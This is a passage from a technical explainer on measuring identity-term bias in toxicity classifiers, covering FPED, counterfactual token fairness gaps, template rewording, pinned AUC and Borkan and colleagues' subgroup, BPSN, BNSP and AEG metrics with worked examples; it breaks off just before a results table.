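Classifier C scores sentences about gay people too high, and classifier D does the same for sentences about Canadians. Classifier E treats the two terms identically but scores one of the harmless patterns incorrectly.

A high AUC doesn't rule out a serious problem. Zhang and colleagues' unmodified classifier had an AUC of 0.993 on the templated set despite its FPED of 3.088. With 50 terms, each term accounts for only 2% of the harmless sentences. If the classifier scored all of one term's harmless sentences above every toxic sentence but ordered everything else correctly, the AUC would still be 0.98.

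### Errors that cancel between templates

Using the same sentences for every term doesn't stop errors from cancelling when FPED pools them, and the scores themselves can cancel too. Suppose a classifier gives two harmless patterns these scores:

| Pattern | Score with "lesbian" | Score with "Muslim" |
|---|---|---|
| I am a ___ person, ask me anything | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| ___ people are just like everyone else | 0.2 | 0.8 |

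At a threshold of 0.5, both terms have an FPR of 50% and FPED is zero, although swapping one term for the other changes the classification of every non-toxic sentence. Threshold-free summaries don't reveal the problem either. The mean score on non-toxic sentences is 0.5 for both terms, and if every toxic sentence scores 0.9, the AUC is 1.

Whether errors cancel depends on the mix of patterns. If the first pattern has an extra blank and so supplies 75% of each term's harmless sentences, the same classifier has FPRs of 75% for "lesbian" and 25% for "Muslim", and its FPED rises from zero to 0.50. If the first pattern supplies 95% of the sentences, its FPED is 0.90.

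### Swapping terms within a sentence

The remedy is to compare versions of the same sentence before averaging. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, proposed a measure that does this, the counterfactual token fairness gap. Write f(x) for the score of a text x, and Φ(x) for the set of texts made by replacing its identity term with each of the others. The gap for one text is

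gap(x) = mean of |f(x) − f(x′)| over all x′ in Φ(x),

and the gap for a test set is the mean over all texts that allow a swap. In the example with "lesbian" and "Muslim", every swap changes the score by 0.6, so the gap is 0.6 even though FPED is zero.

Garg and colleagues' unmodified toxicity model gave "Some people are gay" a score of 0.98. The same sentence scored 0.46 with "Muslim", 0.28 with "Jewish", 0.04 with "Christian" and 0.02 with "straight". If these five are the only terms, the gap for the "gay" sentence is the average absolute difference between its score and the other four, (0.52 + 0.70 + 0.94 + 0.96)/4 = 0.78. The gap for the "straight" sentence is 0.42, although its score is reasonable. The gap therefore shows that the term affects the score, but not which version the model got wrong.

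On a templated set, a gap of zero is a stricter requirement than equalized odds. If swapping terms never changes a score, every term has the same set of scores and therefore the same error rates at every threshold. Equal error rates don't guarantee a gap of zero, because errors can cancel. Garg and colleagues point out that on ordinary comments, neither property implies the other. Two terms may never occur in the same contexts, and a model could then classify every real comment correctly but misclassify the swapped versions.

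A classifier can have a gap of zero and still give wrong scores. Garg and colleagues replaced every listed identity term with a single placeholder, which makes the gap zero by design. "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" then both scored 0.61, so a site with a threshold of 0.5 would wrongly flag both. For terms missing from the list, the placeholder barely reduced the gap, from 0.091 in the unmodified model to 0.090.

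#### When a swap should change the score

"That's so gay" is a common insult and "That's so straight" is not, so a good classifier should score them differently. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals. They expected these pairs to be more common among toxic comments, where the identity term may turn a remark into an attack, so they focused on nontoxic comments.

Their error analysis supports this. They trained a model with a penalty for scoring a comment differently when its group term was swapped, which brought the gap close to zero. The new model missed 83 toxic comments that the original had caught, and one of the researchers judged 27 of them to have asymmetric counterfactuals. None of the 20 toxic comments that only the new model caught had one. Forcing equal scores can therefore make a model miss toxic comments whose toxicity depends on the group named. Templates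 such as "I hate all ___" largely avoid this problem, because the rest of the sentence makes it toxic whichever group it names.

#### Harmless and toxic templates

The unmodified model's gap was 0.180 on harmless templated sentences but 0.061 on toxic ones. Hartmann and colleagues found a similar pattern when they swapped identity terms in sentences they sent to five commercial moderation services. They suggest that other words in a hateful sentence already push its score towards the upper limit, so the identity term can't raise it as much. A small gap on toxic templates may therefore reflect this limit more than fair treatment.

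It makes sense to report results for toxic and non-toxic templates separately, because a single average would mix effects that can differ between them. In *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (2025), retraining with swapped sentences improved the counterfactual measure on non-toxic templates and worsened it on toxic ones.

Hartmann and colleagues subtracted the score with a marginalized group's term from the score with a dominant group's term and kept the sign. The mean difference was −0.24 for "gay", so the word raised scores by 0.24 on average, and −0.05 for LGBTQ+ terms as a whole. The sign shows the direction of the bias, but positive and negative differences can cancel when averaged across sentences, so an evaluator also needs the absolute gap.

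### Rewording the templates

The effect of a term can depend on the words around it. In Wang and Song's tests, Hy4 Preview did not classify "I really can't stand women like you" as hateful, but it did when the same sentence was about trans people. It explained that the sentence about women expressed dislike of one individual. Its explanations showed a similar contrast between women and other groups in 22 of the 30 templates where it missed a statement about women. These explanations may not reflect how the model reached its verdicts, but the verdicts did differ. This model's gap for women would look larger on a test set with many "like you" sentences than on one with few.

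Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, measured how much the wording of templates matters. They trained RoBERTa, a language model, to detect toxicity in Wikipedia comments. To test it, they hand-wrote 43 rewordings of five templates from the later version of Dixon and colleagues' set. Some changes were tiny, such as an added exclamation mark. Others altered the tense, used synonyms or added a phrase, as when "[name] is a [adjective] [identity term]" became "[name] can be described as a [adjective] [identity term]". The researchers filtered the rewordings by majority vote among a small group of language-technology experts.

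The table gives each template's original result, the average for its rewordings and, in brackets, the standard deviation across the rewordings.

| Template | Sentences | FPED, original | FPED, reworded | FNED, original | FNED, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [name] is a [adjective] [term] | 72,000 | 7.52 | 5.65 (1.98) | 1.21 | 2.80 (1.31) |
| Being [term] is [adjective] | 1,600 | 3.71 | 1.66 (1.32) | 1.91 | 3.42 (1.96) |
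| You are a [adjective] [term] | 1,600 | 19.2 | 14.9 (3.65) | 0.24 | 0.56 (0.81) |
| [verb] [term] | 400 | 10.2 | 10.7 (2.54) | 5.60 | 2.19 (2.70) |
| I am [term] / I hate [term] | 100 | 1.96 | 1.93 (1.57) | 1.96 | 6.41 (8.84) |
| **All templates** | **75,700** | **7.69** | **5.78** | **1.22** | **2.77** |

With the model unchanged, rewording the test set lowered overall FPED by 25% and raised overall FNED by 127%. The drop in FPED was 1.9, while Dixon and colleagues' mitigation reduced it by about 2.1 per model. The comparison is rough because the classifiers and the versions of the test set differ, but wording can apparently shift FPED by about as much as a successful mitigation method.

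FPED also varied widely between the original templates. It was 19.2 for "You are a [adjective] [term]", close to the maximum of 25 for 50 terms, but only 3.71 for "Being [term] is [adjective]". An evaluator who used just one of these two templates would have reached a very different conclusion about the model's bias depending on which one they chose.

#### How the overall figures arise

The overall figures match an average of the five templates' results weighted by sentence count. The name template supplies 95% of the sentences, only because its blank for a name multiplies their number, so it almost entirely determines the overall result. If each template counted equally, FPED would fall from 8.5 to 7.0, a drop of 18% instead of 25%, and FNED would rise from 2.2 to 3.1, an increase of 41% instead of 127%.

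At the other extreme, the last template has only one harmless and one toxic sentence per term. A single false positive gives its term an FPR of 1 and raises the overall FPR to 1/50. The gaps then add up to 1.96, with 0.98 from that term and 49 × 0.02 = 0.98 from the others. The published FPED is also 1.96, so the model almost certainly flagged just one harmless sentence. The FNED of 1.96 likewise corresponds to one missed toxic sentence. The jump to 6.41, with a standard deviation of 8.84, therefore comes from a test in which each mistake has a large effect.

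With Dixon and colleagues' original wording of the name template, FPED was 1.87 above the average of the rewordings, which is slightly less than one standard deviation. The original wording was therefore not unusual. Results vary considerably from one wording to another.

The original name template produces sentences such as "Sam is a great gay", which uses "gay" as a noun, and many people find that demeaning. Several rewordings add "person" or "individual" after the term. A classifier that scores "a great gay person" lower than "a great gay" may be responding to a real difference in tone, which could account for part of the fall in FPED. If so, the problem lies partly in the original template's "harmless" label.

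#### Does rewording change which model looks better?

Seshadri and colleagues tested only one toxicity model, so their results can't show whether template wording affects different models equally. Selvam, Dev and colleagues (2022), in *The Tail Wagging the Dog*, tested five models on each of two other bias benchmarks and found that small changes to the benchmarks could reverse the models' bias rankings.

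The first benchmark, WinoGender, tests whether a model interprets a pronoun differently when "he" becomes "she". A typical sentence mentions an engineer and a client, and the model must decide which one the pronoun refers to. The score is the percentage of sentence pairs in which the answer changes with the pronoun's gender. With the original sentences, the base version of the question-answering model UnifiedQA scored 16.7% and the large version 15.4%. When Selvam and colleagues added a descriptive clause after the occupation, as in "the engineer, who was cruel", the large version became much more biased than the base version, scoring 25.5% compared with 15.6%.

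In the second benchmark, BiasNLI, a model must decide whether "The doctor bought a bagel" implies or contradicts "The man bought a bagel". The correct answer is neither, and a model counts as less biased the more often it gives this answer. One older model did so 41.6% of the time and a version of RoBERTa 15.3%. With "did not buy" in both sentences, the figures were 13.4% and 20.0%, so the order reversed. Selvam and colleagues also rebuilt the benchmark 100 times, each time with a random tenth of its 164 occupations. The score ranges for three of the models overlapped considerably, so their order depended on which occupations were included.

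Negated sentences may simply be harder for some models to process. Selvam and colleagues accept this as part of their argument that a benchmark score combines social bias with other weaknesses, and that a change in wording can affect one model's weaknesses more than another's. The same could happen with toxicity classifiers, though neither benchmark uses toxicity labels or FPED.

Later work suggests that rankings are often more stable than scores. *BiAxisBias* (2026) compared eight language models on a bias test with five equivalent wordings. Each model's score varied by 5 to 14 percentage points depending on the wording, but the order of the models under four of the wordings nearly matched the order in the combined results, with rank correlations of 0.93 to 0.98 (1 means an identical order). The fifth wording had a correlation of 0.71, and most of the changes involved models in the middle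 of the ranking. Repeating the same prompt three times changed 6.3% of the outcomes, while using three different wordings changed an average of 10.5%, so some of the variation was unrelated to wording.

A ranking of two models on one set of templates is reasonable evidence if their scores are far apart, but weak evidence if they are close. To check whether the gap is large enough, the evaluator can repeat the comparison with reworded templates and see whether the order holds.

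### Templates as diagnostic probes

One reply to these findings is that templates are diagnostic probes, and their results should not be read as estimates of bias in actual use. According to Selvam and colleagues, WinoGender's creators took this view, saying that their test could demonstrate bias in a model but not prove its absence. Seshadri and colleagues also call templates a convenient and helpful diagnostic tool.

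The reply works for individual failures. A classifier that scores "Some people are gay" at 0.98 has a fault, even if it handles other wordings well and people rarely write that sentence. A developer can investigate the failure and test a fix.

It doesn't work as well for totals such as FPED. A claim that mitigation cut FPED by 29% is about the size of the bias, and that size depends on which patterns the evaluator wrote and how many blanks each one has. Developers also use such tests to compare models. Selvam and colleagues note that this happens with WinoGender, regardless of what its creators intended.

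Good results on templates are also weak evidence that a classifier has no bias. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) reports that Perspective's toxicity scores did not differ meaningfully between groups on the Equity Evaluation Corpus, a templated set about emotions that varies gender and race. Because the corpus does not vary sexual orientation, that test could not have revealed a problem with the word "gay".

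The size of a measured gap, and even whether a mitigation method reduces it, can differ between templates and real comments. Garg and colleagues' unmodified model had a swap gap of 0.180 on harmless templated sentences and 0.140 on short harmless comments from an internet forum. When they added swapped copies of comments to the training data, the gap on forum comments fell to 0.127, but the gap on templated sentences rose to 0.226.

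Developers can also train a model to do well on published templates. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) checked for this in a study of geographic bias by rewording its prompts. Neither of the two commercial models it tested was less biased only under the original wording. However, rewording changed how often one of them, GPT-6 Luna, refused to answer. In one setting, reversing the rating scale raised its refusal rate on questions about intelligence from 10% to 61%. Evaluators who use prompted models as toxicity classifiers could face the same problem, because FPED doesn't account for refusals, which neither flag a text nor pass it.

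### Paraphrased and generated sentences

Seshadri and colleagues recommend larger and more varied sets of templates, which language models now make easy to produce. For example, *Mind the Language Gap* (2025) uses a model to paraphrase questions about bias while keeping the blanks. The model may change the grammatical number, for example by turning "Are {GENDER1} better than {GENDER2}?" into "Is a {GENDER1} better than a {GENDER2}?", so that plural terms no longer fit. The paraphrasing worked more reliably when the prompt specified whether the template was singular or plural. The evaluator inserts the terms after the paraphrasing, so every term still appears in the same sentences, and the spread of results across paraphrases shows how much they depend on wording.

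Paraphrasing finished sentences allows more natural variation but is harder to control. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) used a language model to paraphrase pairs of templated sentences and kept a pair only if both paraphrases still contained their demographic words. Most pairs failed this check, leaving 208. The study measured how clearly language models' internal representations separate demographic groups, not a classifier's errors. After paraphrasing, the groups remained almost perfectly separable, but the measured separation shrank by more than half in the examples given, from 18.8 to 7.6 for age in one model and from 8.3 to 2.8 for gender in another. The templated sentences had correctly shown that the groups were separable but overstated the degree of separation.

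A more ambitious approach is to have a language model write new sentences for each group. Jin, Wanner and Shvets (2024), in *GPT-HateCheck*, argue that templates such as "All ___ are stupid" are too simple and miss the forms that abuse takes against particular groups, such as claims about immigrants and crime. They asked GPT-3.5 for hateful and harmless messages of 24 kinds, such as threats and messages that quote hate speech to condemn it. A second model checked whether each message had the intended meaning and target, and 4,731 of 5,874 passed. Those messages revealed weaknesses in a hate speech detector that the hand-written templates in HateCheck had missed.

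Generated sentences can have the wrong label. One of Jin and colleagues' printed examples calls for the eradication of heterosexuals but is labelled "non-hate", because the category was meant for abuse of unprotected groups such as professions. *SEAHateCheck* (2026), which covers four Southeast Asian languages, includes 19,802 generated test cases and 13,579 from templates. The generated cases were about 50% longer and did not consistently match the group or kind of speech they were meant to test.

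The larger drawback of test sets written by a language model is that different groups no longer have the same sentences. Jin and colleagues' set has 606 messages about women and 741 about Black people, and their content differs too. If a classifier misses more of the hateful messages about one group, the reason may be the group's name or the subtlety of the messages GPT-3.5 wrote about it. Such a set can reveal failures that simple templates miss, but to attribute a failure to the identity term, an evaluator still has to swap the term within the sentence and check that the label remains correct.

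## Pinned AUC and its dependence on class balance

An AUC over a whole test set doesn't show which identity terms a classifier mishandles. Computing a separate AUC for each term may not reveal the bias at all. Dixon and colleagues demonstrated this with a simulated classifier and three groups of comments, each containing one of the words "tall", "average" or "short". The classifier separates toxic from harmless comments well within each group, but it gives much higher scores to comments containing "short", toxic or not.

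The AUC within each group is 0.93. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so raising every score in a group by the same amount doesn't change that group's AUC. The AUC on the three groups combined is 0.79, because many harmless "short" comments score higher than toxic comments from the other groups. This drop indicates a problem but doesn't identify "short" as the affected word.

The published figures also allow a rough estimate of how often the order is wrong. Suppose that the groups are the same size, that half of each is toxic, and that "tall" and "average" comments score alike. Pairs of one toxic and one harmless comment then fall into nine equally common combinations of groups. The AUC is 0.93 in the five that don't mix "short" with another word, so the other four must average about 0.615 for the combined AUC to be 0.79. If toxic "short" comments nearly always outscore harmless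 comments from the other groups, then toxic comments from those groups outscore harmless "short" ones only about 23% of the time.

The same problem arises with other kinds of scores. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, found that comparing within-group AUCs of scores that predict reoffending missed errors in ranking people from different groups. Wang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models*, applied a heart-disease risk equation to US health records. Its within-group AUC was 0.781 for Hispanic patients and 0.777 for non-Hispanic patients. Over all pairs with at least one member of the group, the AUC was 0.710 for Hispanic patients and 0.785 for non-Hispanic patients.

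### Definition

Pinned AUC compares each group with the data as a whole. For a term t, the evaluator builds a test set from two samples of equal size, one from the texts containing t and one from the full test set, and computes the AUC on the result:

pDₜ = s(Dₜ) + s(D), with |s(Dₜ)| = |s(D)|

pAUCₜ = AUC(pDₜ)

D is the full test set, Dₜ is the part that contains t, and s stands for sampling. In the simulated example, the pinned AUC is lowest for "short":

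| Test set | AUC within the group | Pinned AUC | Pairs that mix "short" with another word |
|---|---|---|---|
| tall | 0.93 | 0.84 | 28% |
| average | 0.93 | 0.84 | 28% |
| short | 0.93 | 0.79 | 44% |
| All three combined | – | 0.79 (ordinary AUC) | 44% |

The last column, calculated under the same assumptions as before, explains the result. The classifier's extra mistakes all occur in pairs that mix "short" with another word, and the pinned set for "short" has the most such pairs. The pinned sets for "tall" and "average" also contain some "short" comments, so their values are 0.84 instead of 0.93.

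The result depends on how the evaluator draws the second sample. If that sample excluded the group under examination, the same arithmetic would give about 0.77 for "short" and 0.81 for the other two. Dixon and colleagues describe several such options and leave a full comparison to later work.

With only two groups of equal size, pinned AUC cannot identify the affected one. If the example had just "tall" and "short", each pinned set would contain the same share of mixed pairs, and both groups would have a pinned AUC of about 0.81.

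### The equality difference

Dixon and colleagues summarized the pinned AUCs in the same way as the error rates:

Pinned AUC equality difference = Σₜ |AUC − pAUCₜ|

In the example the sum is 0.05 + 0.05 + 0 = 0.10. The two 0.05 terms come from "tall" and "average", and the zero comes from "short", the only word the classifier treats differently. The zero is a coincidence of having three groups. "Short" comments make up a third of the combined set and two thirds of their own pinned set, and both proportions produce the same share of mixed pairs.

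With 50 terms, the affected term does stand out. If a classifier inflates the scores for just one term, pairs that mix it with other terms make up 4% of the full set, 50% of that term's own pinned set, and 2% of any other term's pinned set. The affected term's gap is therefore about 24 times as large as any other term's. But the other 49 terms together still contribute about two thirds of the sum of the gaps, so the per-term values are again a better guide than the total.

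In Dixon and colleagues' mitigation experiment, the published sums were 6.37 for the baseline, 6.84 for the control with random added text and 4.07 for the mitigated model. The random text raised the sum by 7%, while mitigation cut it by 36%, compared with a 29% cut in FPED. If these sums also cover ten training runs, the baseline's was about 0.64 per model, or an average gap of 0.013 per term.

Badjatiya and colleagues (2020) repeated the comparison in *Stereotypical Bias Removal for Hate Speech Detection Task using Knowledge-based Generalizations*, with the same type of network and the same templated sentences. Their baseline had a sum of 2.785, and Dixon and colleagues' method reduced it to 1.699. The relative reduction of 39% is close to the original 36%, but the absolute baseline value matches neither the original 6.37 nor a tenth of it.

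The squared version of the sum in Google's notebook gives a less clear result. Over three training runs of each version, the sum was 0.036 for the baseline, 0.016 for the mitigated version and 0.076 for the random control. The control's irrelevant text changed the sum more than the mitigation did. Squaring gives large values more weight, so a few badly affected terms in one run could be responsible.

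### Four AUCs in one

Pinned AUC has a more basic weakness. It is a weighted average of four other AUCs, and the weights depend on how many toxic and harmless texts each group has. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, who had proposed the metric a year earlier, showed this in *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019).

AUC is not a sum over individual texts, as *Attributing AUC-ROC to Analyze Binary Classifier Performance* points out, but it is an average over toxic/harmless pairs. An evaluator can therefore sort the pairs into types, compute the AUC for each type and combine the results in proportion to the number of pairs. In a pinned set, each text comes either from the group or from the background, which is the sample of the whole test set. That makes four types of pair:

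| Toxic text from | Harmless text from | AUC on these pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Group | Group | Subgroup AUC |
| Background | Group | BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) |
| Group | Background | BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) |
| Background | Background | Background AUC |

When a classifier scores harmless texts about a group too high, BPSN AUC falls, because those texts outscore toxic texts from the background.

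Write p for the base rate in the group and q for the base rate in the background. Both halves of the pinned set are the same size, so the share of its toxic texts that come from the group is

α = p / (p + q),

and the share of its harmless texts that come from the group is

β = (1 − p) / (2 − p − q).

A randomly chosen pair has its toxic text from the group with probability α and its harmless text from the group with probability β, and the two choices are independent. Therefore

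pAUC = αβ × subgroup AUC + (1 − α)β × BPSN AUC + α(1 − β) × BNSP AUC + (1 − α)(1 − β) × background AUC.

If p equals q, then α and β are both one half and each part has a weight of 0.25, even if the shared base rate isn't 50%. For example, a test set in which 8% of every group's texts are toxic gives the same weights.

### The skewed-data experiment

Borkan, Dixon and colleagues tested the effect on two versions of Perspective's toxicity model. TOXICITY@1 was the initial version, which had a well-known problem with the word "gay", and TOXICITY@6 was built using Dixon and colleagues' mitigation method. The test set contained 1,514 templated sentences with "gay", half of them toxic. They removed half of the non-toxic sentences, which left 1,136, about two thirds of them toxic. They ran 100 trials.

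The pinned AUC of TOXICITY@1 for "gay" rose from 0.87 to 0.91. The model had not changed, and neither had its score for any sentence. Removing sentences at random also leaves each of the four AUCs about where it was, so almost all of the rise must come from the weights. With p = 2/3 and q = 1/2, α is 4/7 and β is 2/5:

| Part | AUC for "gay", TOXICITY@1 | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
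| Background AUC | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Subgroup AUC | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| BNSP AUC | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| BPSN AUC | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| **Pinned AUC** | | **0.87** | **0.91** |

The subgroup, BPSN and BNSP values come from *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019). The background value of 0.94 is an estimate, chosen because it reproduces both pinned AUCs.

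Nearly all of the bias appears in BPSN AUC. Its value is 0.57, which means that a toxic sentence without "gay" outscores a harmless sentence with it only slightly more often than chance. Removing half of the harmless "gay" sentences cut the weight of BPSN AUC by almost a third, because every pair it covers includes a harmless "gay" sentence. Most of the lost weight went to BNSP AUC, which is perfect. Removing half of the toxic "gay" sentences instead would have raised the weight of BPSN AUC to 0.34 and lowered the pinned AUC to about 0.83.

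For TOXICITY@6, the pinned AUC rose only from 0.96 to 0.97. Its BPSN AUC was 0.84, so the new weights masked less bias. The difference between the two models therefore shrank from 0.09 to 0.06, and an evaluator using the skewed data would have underestimated the improvement by about a third.

### Base rates in real comments

The skew in the experiment was mild compared with that in actual discussions. In a set of 1.8 million forum comments that Borkan and colleagues released, 8% of all comments were toxic, compared with 28.4% of those that mention gay people. The next table applies the formula to some of these base rates. The last column shows what the pinned AUC would be if a classifier scored every group as TOXICITY@1 scored the templated sentences with "gay".

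| Comments about | Toxic share | Weight of BPSN AUC | Pinned AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A group with the average base rate | 8.0% | 0.25 | 0.87 |
| Women | 13.7% | 0.18 | 0.91 |
| Transgender people | 21.3% | 0.13 | 0.93 |
| Gay people | 28.4% | 0.10 | 0.94 |

The classifier treats the four groups identically, yet their pinned AUCs range from 0.87 to 0.94. Pinned AUC also gives the least weight to false positives for groups with high base rates, even though a classifier is most likely to have learned to treat those groups' names as toxic. Missed abuse gets the least weight for groups with low base rates, because the weight on BNSP AUC rises with the base rate.

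Pinned AUC can also rank groups wrongly. Garg, Masud and colleagues write that the group with the lowest pinned AUC is usually taken to suffer the most bias, but they caution that the metric depends heavily on how labels are distributed. On the templated set, TOXICITY@1 had a BPSN AUC of 0.43 for "homosexual", even lower than for "gay". At a base rate of 28.4%, that would still give a pinned AUC of 0.93. A group with a BPSN AUC of 0.57 and a base rate of 13.7% would have a pinned AUC of 0.91 and would appear more affected, despite its higher BPSN AUC.

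Unequal base rates cannot create a gap in pinned AUC if the classifier scores every group alike. When toxic texts have the same score distribution in every group, and harmless texts do too, the four AUCs are equal and their weights make no difference. Base rates affect the result only when the classifier is biased, which is a problem because the metric is meant to measure that bias.

### When the metric is usable

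Pinned AUCs are comparable between groups if every group has the same base rate. Dixon and colleagues' templated set meets this condition by design, so differences in base rate don't skew their results. Badjatiya and colleagues object that the requirement makes the metric hard to extend, since every new term needs its own balanced set of labelled examples.

An evaluator could balance real comments by discarding some of them, but this would lose a lot of data. Borkan and colleagues' data include 10,997 comments about gay people, and bringing their toxic share down to 8% would mean discarding nearly four fifths of the toxic ones. Reweighting the pairs so that each part counts for a quarter would keep all the comments, but it requires computing all four AUCs first, which leaves little reason to merge them.

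Pinned AUC loses information by merging its component AUCs, even when their weights are equal. A classifier that scores a group too high lowers BPSN AUC but may raise BNSP AUC, which partly offsets the drop. A quarter of the total is background AUC, which has almost nothing to do with the group. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, derive a formula for how little an aggregate AUC constrains one of its parts. By this formula, a pinned AUC of 0.87 with equal weights is compatible with any BPSN AUC from 0.48 to 1.

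Cieślak and Łubiński encountered the problem with programs that each check whether an AI model's answers meet one of several requirements. They measured each checker by its AUC for overall success. As the AI model learned to meet the checker's requirement, the checker could detect a smaller share of the model's failures. In one test, the AUC of a perfect checker fell from 0.833 to 0.515 for this reason alone. They recommend measuring a checker on the failures it is meant to catch.

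Borkan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for toxicity classifiers and proposed reporting subgroup, BPSN and BNSP AUC separately. Each metric draws its toxic texts from one source and its harmless texts from one source, so a change in the base rate changes the number of pairs but not which sources they come from. In the skewed-data experiment, BPSN AUC for "gay" would have stayed at about 0.57. Later work on reducing bias, such as *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists* (2022), reports these three metrics, averaged over identity terms.

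Wang, Hong and colleagues proposed their pooled AUC in August 2026 to give one number per group, because comparing every pair of groups becomes unwieldy. It leaves out the background pairs but still weights the other three types by how many pairs each has. For a small group with the forum data's base rates for gay people, BPSN AUC would have a weight of about 18%, compared with about 50% if the base rates were equal. They leave the metric's behaviour on imbalanced data to future work.

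## AUC metrics that compare a group with the background

Borkan and colleagues replaced pinned AUC with five metrics, each of which compares two of four sets of texts. Two sets contain the toxic and the non-toxic texts that mention the group being examined. The other two contain the toxic and the non-toxic texts that don't mention it, which together form the background.

### Five metrics from four sets

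Three of the metrics are the subgroup, BPSN and BNSP AUCs that pinned AUC combines. The other two are average equality gaps (AEGs), which compare group texts with background texts of the same true class.

| Metric | Definition | Best value |
|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | Pr(toxic group text > non-toxic group text) | 1 |
| BPSN AUC | Pr(toxic background text > non-toxic group text) | 1 |
| BNSP AUC | Pr(toxic group text > non-toxic background text) | 1 |
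| Toxic AEG | ½ − Pr(toxic background text > toxic group text) | 0 |
| Non-toxic AEG | ½ − Pr(non-toxic background text > non-toxic group text) | 0 |

Each ">" compares the scores of two randomly chosen texts, and a tie counts as half. The AEGs should be near zero because either of two texts of the same class should be equally likely to score higher. The original names, "positive AEG" for toxic texts and "negative AEG" for non-toxic ones, are confusing because either gap can be above or below zero.

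With these definitions, an AEG above zero means that the group's texts tend to score higher than the background's. The paper also defines the toxic AEG as an area between two curves. As printed, that definition has the opposite sign, but the paper's results follow the convention used here. Testing new code on a case with a known answer would catch a sign error.

Take these invented scores:

| | Non-toxic | Toxic |
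|---|---|---|
| Background | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.45 | 0.40, 0.60, 0.70, 0.90 |
| Comments with "gay" | 0.35, 0.65 | 0.75, 0.80 |

- Subgroup AUC: both toxic "gay" comments outscore both harmless ones, so the value is 4/4 = 1.
- BPSN AUC: all four toxic background comments outscore the harmless "gay" comment at 0.35, but only two outscore the one at 0.65. The value is 6/8 = 0.75.
- BNSP AUC: both toxic "gay" comments outscore every harmless background comment, so the value is 8/8 = 1.
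- Toxic AEG: the background comment has the higher score in two of eight pairs, so the gap is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25.
- Non-toxic AEG: the background comment has the higher score in one of eight pairs, so the gap is 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.375.

The classifier can tell toxic from harmless "gay" comments, but it scores both kinds too high, so only the BPSN AUC falls among the three AUCs. Google's *Hands-on Tutorial* (2019) likewise treats a BPSN AUC below the BNSP AUC as a sign of false positives for the group. The tutorial leaves out groups with fewer than 100 comments to limit noise.

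#### The link to error rates

These metrics average error-rate gaps over many thresholds. If an evaluator sets the threshold at the score of each toxic background text in turn and subtracts the background's FPR from the group's each time, the average difference equals the background AUC minus the BPSN AUC. In the example, the thresholds are 0.40, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.90. At these thresholds, the group's FPRs are 50%, 50%, 0% and 0%, and the background's are 25%, 0%, 0% and 0%. The average difference is 18.75 percentage points, which equals the 0.1875 difference between the background AUC (0.9375) and the BPSN AUC (0.75).

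The non-toxic AEG is the same average with thresholds at the scores of the *harmless* background texts. About half of those thresholds would flag more than half of the harmless background texts, so no site would use them. The toxic AEG averages the background's FNR minus the group's FNR over thresholds at the scores of the toxic background texts.

The background AUC is a better baseline for BPSN AUC than a perfect score of 1. If a classifier performs poorly on toxic background texts, BPSN AUC will be low for every group, however fairly the classifier treats them.

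### Seven score patterns

Borkan and colleagues simulated seven ways in which a group's scores can differ from the background's and computed all five metrics for each.

| Group's scores compared with the background | Subgroup AUC | BPSN AUC | BNSP AUC | Toxic AEG | Non-toxic AEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly higher | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Much higher | 1.00 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
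| Much higher, with mostly toxic texts in the group | 1.00 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Much lower | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.77 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Toxic and harmless texts closer together | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.99 | −0.48 | 0.48 |
| More widely spread, no overlap between classes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| More widely spread, with overlap | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.03 | −0.03 |

When the group's scores are slightly higher, only the AEGs reveal the shift, because almost every toxic text still outscores almost every harmless one. A suitable threshold would therefore work for both the group and the background. When the group's scores are much higher, BPSN AUC drops to 0.76, and when they are much lower, BNSP AUC drops to 0.77. Changing the mix of toxic and harmless texts in the group leaves all five values the same, but it can change pinned AUC.

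A rough calculation shows why the AEGs and the cross-group AUCs complement each other. If two sets of scores follow normal distributions, the probability that a score from the first exceeds one from the second is

Φ((μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²)),

where μ and σ are the means and standard deviations and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With equal standard deviations, an AEG of 0.42 corresponds to a shift of about two standard deviations. The BPSN values then imply that the large shift is a little over four. The AEG has nearly reached its maximum of 0.50 before BPSN AUC begins to fall, so it can reveal a small shift but can't distinguish a large one from a huge one.

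If a group's toxic and harmless scores move closer together, the group's texts are harder to separate and subgroup AUC falls. The two average equality gaps (AEGs) then have opposite signs, because the toxic texts score too low and the harmless ones too high, and their average would be zero.

None of the five metrics detects that a group's scores are more spread out than the background's if toxic and harmless scores don't overlap, even though the wider spread can cause unequal error rates. Suppose harmless background texts score evenly between 0.20 and 0.30, harmless group texts score evenly between 0.05 and 0.45, and all toxic texts score above 0.45. At a threshold of 0.35, the classifier flags a quarter of the group's harmless texts and none of the background's, but the three AUCs are all 1 and the non-toxic AEG is zero. Borkan and colleagues leave it to the user to decide whether such a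 spread is a problem, and advise using a more sensitive metric if it is.

### Two versions of Perspective

The same paper applied the metrics to TOXICITY@1 and TOXICITY@6, Perspective's models before and after mitigation, using the 77,000 templated sentences. The published results cover the 20 terms with the worst values, including these:

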